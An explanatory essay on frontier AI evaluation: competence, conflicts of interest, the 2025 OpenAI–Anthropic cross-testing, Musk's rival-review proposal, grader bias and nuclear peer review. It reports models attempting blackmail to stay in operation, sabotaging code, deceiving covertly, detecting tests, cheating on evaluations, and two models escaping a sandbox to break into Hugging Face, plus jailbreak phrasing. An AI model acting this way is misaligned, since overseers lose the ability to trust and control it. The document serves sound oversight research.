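# Must the evaluators of frontier AI models also build them? Competence and conflicts of interest

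## What evaluating a frontier model takes, and where conflicts of interest arise

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. Evaluators test what the models can do and how safe they are. For example, they test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. Developers and governments use the results when deciding whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs.

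An evaluator may be a team inside the developer, a rival company, a government institute or an independent organisation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. The people best able to find a fault in a model therefore often have a reason to overlook it or keep quiet. Older industries have the same problem. Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing aircraft, and shipowners pay the organisations that certify their ships. How serious the problem is for AI depends on how much of an evaluation requires experience of building models.

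### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluator begins by choosing a risk and working out how a model could contribute to it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, described how it does this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI staff map the paths from an ability, such as writing certain kinds of code, to a harm, such as an attack on a power grid. They then look for capability thresholds, meaning abilities that point to severe risk and should trigger some action. Ideally, the evaluator decides in advance which test result counts as crossing the threshold.

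Evaluators then need tasks, which range from exam questions to simulated computer networks that the model has to break into. It is hard to make these tasks measure the ability that matters. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that questions about pathogens may test general microbiology and reveal little about whether a model could help to make a weapon.

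Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators may rewrite prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, adjust its settings, bypass its safeguards or train it further on similar tasks. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. One tester uses a plain prompt and records 30%. Another gives the same model better tools and more time, and records 60%. If the developer relies on the lower score, it can release the model without the extra safeguards. Even 60% may understate the model's ability, since a more skilful tester might get a higher score. Success is also easier to check than failure, because any competent reviewer can confirm a solved task from the logs, while an unsolved task may reflect the model's limits or the tester's.

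Gaps of this size occur in practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, made up of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize runs the benchmark and gives every model the same plain software to play with. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's software and 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. For a later OpenAI model, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's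 features.

Evaluation also takes computing power. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that a model could use on each task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled human about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Models completed around 8% of the narrow hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. Extra tokens do not always help, and on a health benchmark every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. But the test set-up can itself cause performance to level off, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Evaluators also cannot count on better models to make the set-up matter less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scores under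 different software around the model and found that, among Anthropic's models, the gap between scores grew with capability on the harder tasks.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If a tester tunes prompts on the same questions that produce the final result, the result overstates what the model can do on other questions. NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the set and keep the rest unseen for the final test. Evaluators also have to read the logs for cheating, since a model may look up the answers online or delete a check it fails.

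Evaluators also need to find out whether the model behaves differently because it is being tested. This matters most when they are measuring what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that detects a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a paper with British government authors, describes both errors. The simplest check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses this problem.

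Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's staff suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this account from Anthropic's own report on the model. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internal workings, which would explain why it could not run the same experiment.

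Evidence from training helps evaluators interpret test results. They may want to know which data the model learned from, which behaviour the developer rewarded and how earlier versions acted. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or behave well because it learned in training to recognise safety tests. Developers hold this evidence and decide how much of it outsiders see.

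Finally, someone has to check the reasoning that leads from the test results to a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The Frontier Model Forum calls this "holistic review". The reviewer looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. In the hacking example, a reviewer would ask why the tester who recorded 30% stopped there.

### Three versions of the competence claim

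People who say that evaluating frontier models well requires building them may mean any of three things, which matter for different steps of an evaluation. The strongest version is that the evaluating organisation must be building such models now. A weaker one is that it must employ people who have built them. The weakest is that it must have the developer's information and enough computing power, whatever its staff did before.

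| Step | What the evaluator needs | Version of the claim that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Knowledge of weapons, hacking or other harms; sometimes classified information | None |
| Building tasks | Subject experts and skill in test design | Mostly none; past building helps with tasks about AI research itself |
| Elicitation | Skill with prompts, tools and further training; computing power | Access and past building; present building if the newest techniques are secret |
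| Checking for changed behaviour under test | The model's reasoning and internal workings | Access, and past building to interpret what the internals show |
| Reading evidence from training | Training records, earlier versions of the model, interviews with staff | Access above all; past or present building to know what is unusual |
| Judging the whole | The full evidence and independence of mind | Access; past building helps a reviewer to see what is missing |

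The case for the strongest version is that techniques change within months and developers do not publish all of them, so a former employee's knowledge is soon out of date. The elicitation evidence only partly supports this. OpenAI found the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 set-up because its staff knew how the company trains and deploys its models. Yet any customer could switch on the two settings, and ARC Prize, which builds no frontier models, was using them by September, once it had the information. AISI, which does not build frontier models either, measured the effect of larger token budgets by paying for the tokens. Both cases support the access version, but only for tests of ability that an outsider can run through a developer's ordinary interface. They do not show whether an outsider could make sense of a training record.

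Developers may be less competent than outside evaluators at choosing which risks to test and writing the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum itself acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects.

Each version also brings its own conflict of interest. If only an organisation that currently builds frontier models can evaluate one, only the developer and its competitors qualify. Former builders may still own shares in their old employer and have friends who work there. Outsiders who rely on the developer for access need its goodwill, even when they work on its premises, as staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR have done.

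### Five conflicts of interest

The most familiar conflict of interest arises when a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, because the evaluator knows that the developer can hire someone else after a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A single fee paid in advance, whatever the finding, would reduce the pressure on the evaluator but not remove it, because the evaluator would still hope for repeat business.

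It is harder to predict which way a rival will be biased than which way fees will bias an evaluator. A rival may gain customers from a damaging report on a competitor, so it has a reason to exaggerate. But it may also hold back if it expects the competitor to test its models next, or fears that a scandal would bring regulation on the whole industry.

A developer reviews its own methods whenever it tests its own model, since the staff who report that a safeguard fails are reporting on their colleagues' work and perhaps their own. An outside firm does the same if it advises a developer on its safeguards and then assesses them. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, a rule modeled on American law for financial auditors.

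Individual evaluators can have personal ties to a developer through shares, a past job, the hope of a future one, or family members who work there. These ties can survive any arrangement between organisations. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people step aside if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the assessed company. Such a rule deals with shares but does little about hopes of a job, or about the shared social circles and outlook that the same paper describes among evaluators and developers' staff.

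Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for continued access, because the developer decides who sees the next model, how early and in what depth. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry resources and feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. In the paper's own study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which requires the ability to run, repeat and sustain tests, but it still identifies a form of dependence that a check on payments alone would miss.

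### Finding a fault and reporting it

An expert evaluator's conflict of interest can outweigh their greater competence. The chance that an evaluator reports a fault is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found. If an expert with a conflict of interest finds 90% of faults and reports half of those, they report 45% of all faults. A less expert independent evaluator who finds 60% and reports 90% of those reports 54%. These figures are invented, and the result is easily reversed. The expert would report more faults than the independent evaluator if they reported more than 60% of those they found.

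The expert and the independent evaluator can also both take part. If they test the model separately and their successes are unrelated, the chance that at least one reports a given fault is about 75%. If the expert must instead hand over every record, and the independent evaluator recognises in them whatever the expert found and decides what to report, the chance rises to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). That result depends heavily on whether the expert can leave things out of the records.

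The calculation leaves out several things. It treats finding and reporting as separate, but a person who would rather not find a fault may look less hard. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can shape what experts in general notice, without conscious intent. Independence can also lower the chance of finding a fault, if the developer gives an outsider less access than it gives its own staff. The calculation ignores false alarms, which matter when the evaluator is a rival. It counts all faults equally, although the hardest to find may be the most dangerous. And a report has no effect unless somebody who can delay or change a release acts on it.

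### Who evaluates now, and who should

Developers run most of the evaluations they disclose. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the body that ran it and to that body's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and developers fund some of them. The rest of the outside evaluators' funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

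These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. They omit tests that a developer ran but left out of the card, and outside tests that the card does not cite. The counts also don't measure depth, since a quick run of a public benchmark and a month of expert probing may each be one entry. The 68% reflects developers' choices as well as evaluators' abilities, because outside evaluations mostly happen when a developer invites or commissions them, as Kalkar and colleagues observe. It therefore doesn't show that outsiders lack the skill. In the Frontier Model Forum report, developers argue that outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems deeply. That reason is sound for training evidence, though it comes from an interested party.

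In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that no single arrangement suits every evaluation. They focus on who should design evaluations, though they find design hard to separate from running evaluations and interpreting the results. They compare four arrangements: government institutes design evaluations themselves, design them jointly with hired experts, fund third parties to design them, or leave the work to the AI companies.

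To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable, then which of those are suitable. Some of their criteria concern the risk: the expertise it calls for, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how well the designer's incentives fit with preventing the harm. Others concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, the technical skill it takes, and how easily somebody else could verify the result. A company with a conflict of interest can still be chosen, but it then matters more whether a public body could verify its work and would notice if the evaluation did not work.

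The memo recommends different evaluators for its worked examples. It recommends that government test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access to the model and possibly classified data. For a study of whether a model helps people to use public information towards such a weapon, it suggests that governments fund several third parties and perhaps also oblige companies to develop evaluations that others can verify. It suggests the same for tests of hacking misuse that need only ordinary access. These are the judgements of experts after a workshop, and nobody has checked the criteria against a record of evaluations that succeeded or failed. The test assigned to government also needs the deepest access to the model, and unless the law compels the developer to grant that access, the government institute depends on the developer's goodwill like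 any other outsider.

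## AI companies testing each other's models

Rival developers are the only outside evaluators that meet even the strongest version of the competence claim, which requires evaluators to be building frontier models at the time of the test. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and published the results that August. A year later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, proposed that the leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release.

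### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which were already on the market. According to OpenAI (2025), each company relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses. It usually left their reasoning on, so they worked through a problem in writing before answering.

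OpenAI's tests covered four areas. The first was whether a model follows the instructions of the business deploying it when a user tries to override them. In one test the model had to keep a password secret, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The second area was jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and complied most often when the prompt rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past.

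The third area was factual error. Without access to the web, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered far more, so they gave more correct answers and more invented ones. On one set of short factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

OpenAI tested the fourth area, scheming, by putting each model through 13 simulated work assignments, 100 times each, and counting how often it deceived or worked against the people in charge. In one assignment, the model can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, and the two companies' rates were almost the same.

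Anthropic looked at other behaviour. According to an unsigned summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, AI agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Staff also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had the chance to blackmail somebody or leak documents.

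GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated wrongdoers much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did, giving detailed assistance with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions after first resisting them. The Claude models succeeded most often at covert sabotage, mainly because they were generally better at long tasks. On most measures, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, although o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

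Neither set of results supports a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI had written many of its tests to make its own models fail. Its human testers had found conversations that made particular OpenAI models misbehave, and it replayed these word for word to Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Testing both companies' models under the same conditions could also hide real protections. OpenAI's models accept instructions from the deploying business through a separate channel, but OpenAI left this channel out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent. When OpenAI restored it in a test where the model must act as a maths tutor without giving away answers, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

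Most of Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models ran on text-based software that did not follow OpenAI's recommended way of using its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required the tester to write the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI does not let outside users do.

### What an outsider would have missed

A capable outsider with the same access and tests could probably have obtained every result in OpenAI's report. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, and Apollo Research, which builds no frontier models, helped design the scheming scenarios. The most important correction came when OpenAI's staff read through the logs of a large sample of jailbreak results and concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader caused most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

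OpenAI's staff noticed that o3 usually wrote openly in its reasoning that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception while deceiving. Experience of building such models may have helped more with this observation than with the others, since people who read the reasoning of unreleased models every day may spot such a difference sooner. But Apollo also reads models' reasoning, and the comparison did not require knowledge of how either company trains its models.

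In 2025, outsiders lacked the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed by drawing on years of work with their own models. OpenAI had a private collection of prompts, and Anthropic had investigator agents. But such tests can be shared, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that in October 2025 the company released Petri, a tool in which AI agents build test scenarios for other models, as open-source software.

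The trouble with the API also counts against the strongest version of the competence claim. Anthropic's staff were as skilled as anyone at getting results out of Claude, but the way they set up OpenAI's models may have limited those models' performance. OpenAI said its deep familiarity with its own models was one reason a fair comparison was difficult. Developers evidently have some elicitation skill that is specific to their own models and that rivals lack.

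A rival also lacks evidence that only the developer holds. OpenAI's public API access did not let it see Claude's training records or internal workings. A rival does not see how people use the model either. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that real use provides evidence that complements test prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

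The exercise did bring new ideas. OpenAI credited Anthropic with trying unusual areas, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's own tests did not emphasise, but said the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". That is a reason to have several evaluators, whether or not they build models.

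Anthropic has since tested other developers' models without a joint exercise. In October 2025 it published a comparison of how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI handled conflicts of values, using more than 300,000 queries. In July 2026 it published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems. A company can test any model it can buy access to, but such a model is usually already on the market. Access on special terms is less dependable. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon after the 2025 exercise, following a dispute over terms of use.

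### Musk's proposal

Musk wants rival AI companies to test each other's models before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) describes the first version of his proposal, from an interview published by *The Economist* on 23 July 2026. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if a company had flagged a problem that was not being fixed. Musk made the strongest version of the claim that evaluating frontier models competently requires building them, arguing that an official who "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release.

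Testing each other's models would go beyond existing cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not xAI, exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. They do not show each other unreleased models.

Musk gave more detail about his plan in mid-September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies would run a shared set of safety tests on one another's models and raise the alarm if they saw a problem. Musk said this would be better than companies "grading your own homework". He also thought it could start quickly because nobody would have to set up a new regulator, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻 [The Paper], 2026).

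Other industry leaders had already taken positions on safety, though not in response to Musk's plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development and third-party evaluation. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, then explained that he agreed about the danger but not with every part of the remedy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed support for stronger safety measures. In July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, while Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Both proposals give government a larger role than Musk's plan does.

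The White House's position is closer to Musk's. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that it would prefer the industry to find ways to police itself. A White House official told her that the companies have the most expertise in AI, but complained in the same conversation that the leading ones "haven't agreed on anything". The companies may know the most about building models, but that expertise does not cover every risk or make a company willing to report its own faults.

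When Curi's article appeared on 18 September, the plan was still a voluntary suggestion, and some people thought it unlikely to happen because the companies compete fiercely. Chinese participation faced a further obstacle. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that a sweeping agreement on AI was unlikely at the following week's meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. However, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw an opening for safety talks with Beijing.

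### Skill, motive and secrecy

The best argument for having AI companies test each other's models is that rivals have the staff and computing power for a demanding test, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. They could also start at once. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, argued after the 2025 exercise that such collaboration matters more as AI enters a "consequential" stage of development.

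Competition gives AI companies a motive to find faults in each other's models, but also to exaggerate them. The heads of the companies are often hostile to one another. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered one public quarrel, two months before the summit. In *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* (Axios, 2026), a former colleague of Musk's at Tesla said that Altman is inclined to do the opposite of what Musk does. A lot of money is also at stake. In September, Anthropic was seeking as much as $100 billion from a stock market listing, according to a Reuters report cited by 澎湃新闻. If xAI had issued a warning about a Claude model at that time, investors would have struggled to tell whether the danger was real or xAI was just attacking a competitor.

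Some false alarms would be easy to expose, because the logs show whether a model broke into a simulated network. A claim that a model tends to deceive people is harder to settle, because it depends on whether the test scenario was realistic. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have treated the other unfairly. OpenAI pointed out grading mistakes that had counted against Claude, and Anthropic ranked OpenAI's o3 above its own model. But both companies had volunteered, and no release depended on the results.

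Rivals may instead go easy on each other. If reporting a fault would win a developer $10 million of business from a competitor, but the competitor would retaliate with a harsh report that cost the developer $15 million, the developer does better to keep quiet. Silence is harder to maintain when there are more testers. If five rivals all find the fault and each independently has a 50% chance of staying silent, the chance that nobody reports it is only about 3%. But their decisions would not be independent if all five feared new regulation.

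That fear could also affect the shared tests. If the companies write the tests themselves, they can agree on ones that all their models will pass. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of calling for safety in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. Nuclear operators have long reviewed one another, as have accounting firms, and their record offers some evidence on whether such reviewers are lenient. Some of the rules now proposed for AI would bar competitors from acting as certifiers.

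Trade secrets are a more immediate obstacle. Rivals with early access would learn what a competitor is about to sell and how good it is. They could also collect large numbers of the model's outputs and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. In July, Amodei called for tighter controls on distillation, so he would presumably be reluctant to give Chinese competitors unreleased models in September. Developers could require rivals to test on the developer's own computers, or to keep their testers apart from their product teams. Either precaution would take up part of a one- or two-week test period.

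Competition law could also be an obstacle. It generally restricts competitors from sharing commercially sensitive plans and from agreeing to hold back products. Testing each other's models would involve sharing such plans, and if a tester's warning delayed a release, it might also involve an agreement to hold back a product. Cooperation on safety is not automatically unlawful, but before starting, the companies would probably want clear limits on what testers could pass on and an assurance from the competition authorities.

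A developer might not act on even an honest and accurate warning from a rival, because delaying a model means losing ground to competitors that do not delay. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this is why no company can credibly slow down alone, and why developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that applies to all of them at once. Musk's plan lets the government step in when a company leaves a problem unfixed, but officials would then have to decide whether the rival or the developer was right, a technical judgement Musk thinks they are poorly placed to make.

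A review shortly before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during earlier testing. In the week of Musk's July interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The two models did this to cheat on an internal evaluation. Sending an unreleased model to five rivals would create more places where such an escape could happen.

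### Test tools and grading models made by developers

Outside evaluators already rely on developers in a less visible way, by using their software. Besides Petri, Anthropic has released Bloom, which generates tests for a chosen behaviour. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks outside evaluators who measure the abilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline test in Codex, the company's coding agent.

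The playbook is mostly about the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks earlier steps and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI recommends matching the harness to the claim being tested. To estimate the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a generous budget. To compare models, it should hold conditions fixed, and to test safeguards, it should copy the best attack a realistic adversary could mount. OpenAI also offers advice on elicitation, and has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

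Much of this advice runs against OpenAI's immediate interest, since a developer that wanted its models to look harmless would prefer evaluators to use a weak harness. OpenAI cites another AISI test of larger token budgets, in which a tenfold increase improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%. OpenAI also warns that scores can be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about six after human reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by cheating.

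The conflict of interest is greater when evaluators compare different companies' models. OpenAI also suggests Codex as an example of a fixed harness for these comparisons, but software that a company develops around its own models may suit them better than it suits other companies' models. The playbook mentions a benchmark on which switching to Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, changed both the scores and the costs. Evaluators have alternatives, such as Inspect, which AISI created. METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect and then retested the models to keep the results comparable.

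Evaluators can use a developer's tool and still find flaws in that developer's models. AISI used OpenAI's Codex to build an attack on the safeguards of GPT-5.5, and found a single method that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. A subtler danger is that if most evaluators relied on the same tool, such as Petri, they could all miss a kind of misbehaviour that its scenarios do not provoke. Because Petri is open source, outsiders can at least look for such gaps and add scenarios.

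Evaluators also use AI models as graders, because nobody can read many thousands of long conversations. A grader might favour answers from its own family of models, either because it recognises them or because they fit its standard for a good answer. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI found that its automatic grader made mistakes about every model but more often about Claude. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to avoid renting to families with babies, old people and disabled people. Claude Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and said to apply them equally to everybody, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader seems to have missed refusals that redirected the user helpfully, which would penalise any model that refuses this way, whichever company made it.

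Anthropic used Claude models for much of its scoring and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. o3 still did better than Opus 4, so any bias towards Claude was too weak to reverse that result, but it could have narrowed the gap.

Evaluators can measure how much graders favor their own company's model by having graders from two companies score the same answers. Suppose company A's grader gives A's model 80 points and B's model 70, while B's grader gives them 74 and 76. A's model is 10 points ahead according to A's grader and 2 points behind according to B's. If each grader's only bias is a fixed bonus for its own company's model, the two bonuses add up to 12 points, whatever the true difference in quality. To find out how the 12 points divide between the graders, people have to mark a sample of the answers themselves. If they put A's model 4 points ahead, each grader was adding 6.

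## Peer review among nuclear operators and among accounting firms

American accounting firms began reviewing one another's audit work in the 1970s, and American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s. In both forms of peer review, the inspectors come from other firms in the industry, so they know the work from doing it. The nuclear system still operates and has a good reputation. Congress ended peer review among auditors of public companies in 2002, months after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen passed a peer review despite the collapse of its client Enron.

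### How nuclear operators inspect a plant

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey stricter government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utility chief executives make up most of its board, and the utilities pay for it according to the number of reactors they own.

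The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO evaluated the country's 66 nuclear sites, each about once every two years. Each team had about 20 members. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only.

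The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks on site. Evaluators watch operators handle emergencies in a simulator and, where they can, observe a start-up or shutdown. They also examine how the plant investigates its own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants merely to tick boxes. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two. IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union branch, told its members at one plant that a visiting team had identified five strengths and two areas for improvement.

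INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. When the commission wrote, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40–50% had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. The public never sees the grades, but at a yearly conference INPO's president reveals every site's grade to the chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that earned a 1. One chief executive said that this gets the top level of the industry "focused on the poor performer". Other companies may then lend staff to the poorly graded plant. The conference still takes place, and the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, spoke there in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

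The operators' mutual insurer also looks at the grades every year and charges the best sites lower premiums. It would probably consider withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. The NRC backs up this system with its own inspections and can order a plant to close. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

INPO recruits experts by matching industry pay, which government inspectorates often cannot do. In 2010 it had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors it covered.

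### Peach Bottom

The Deepwater Horizon commission attributes INPO's reputation for toughness largely to its dealings with Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. A January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a member of the company's board gives a more detailed account. Austin, a senior executive of the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

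INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984 and gave it a 5 a year later. Because the company's managers were defensive, Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a team back to check on progress, and travelled to Philadelphia for a private meeting. In October 1986 the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that its operators were sleeping on shift.

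Those reports came from engineers the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management first and went to the NRC when nothing changed. When the company interviewed staff, at least one described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games and rubber-band fights.

The commission's chapter gives INPO more credit than Pate did. It says that INPO's inspectors had reported sleeping employees and that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. In his chronology, Pate does not list sleeping among INPO's findings before the shutdown, and he attributes the NRC's order to the reports about operators. The chapter also says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after receiving one. INPO's experts had correctly identified weak supervision and low standards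 but did not get the company to fix them. They also appear to have missed the worst behaviour, which people at the plant every night could see.

INPO had more influence after the plant was shut down. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and the plant's managers, but INPO and a panel of industry advisers traced the trouble to head office. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September 1987. At a meeting the following month, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate therefore sent his letter to the board. In it, he called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

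The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, which covered the NRC's 1989 vote to let the plant restart. That sum included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The fine was much smaller than the cost of replacement power and repairs, so the regulator's main leverage was its power to keep the plant from running.

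### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why peer review among nuclear utilities survived competing egos and interests. Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews and describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident. After it, each utility knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees calls what followed "communitarian regulation", in which peers hold one another to a shared idea of professional duty. The American government gives a similar explanation in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which adds that the utilities, though they oversee INPO, gave it the authority to pressure any one of them.

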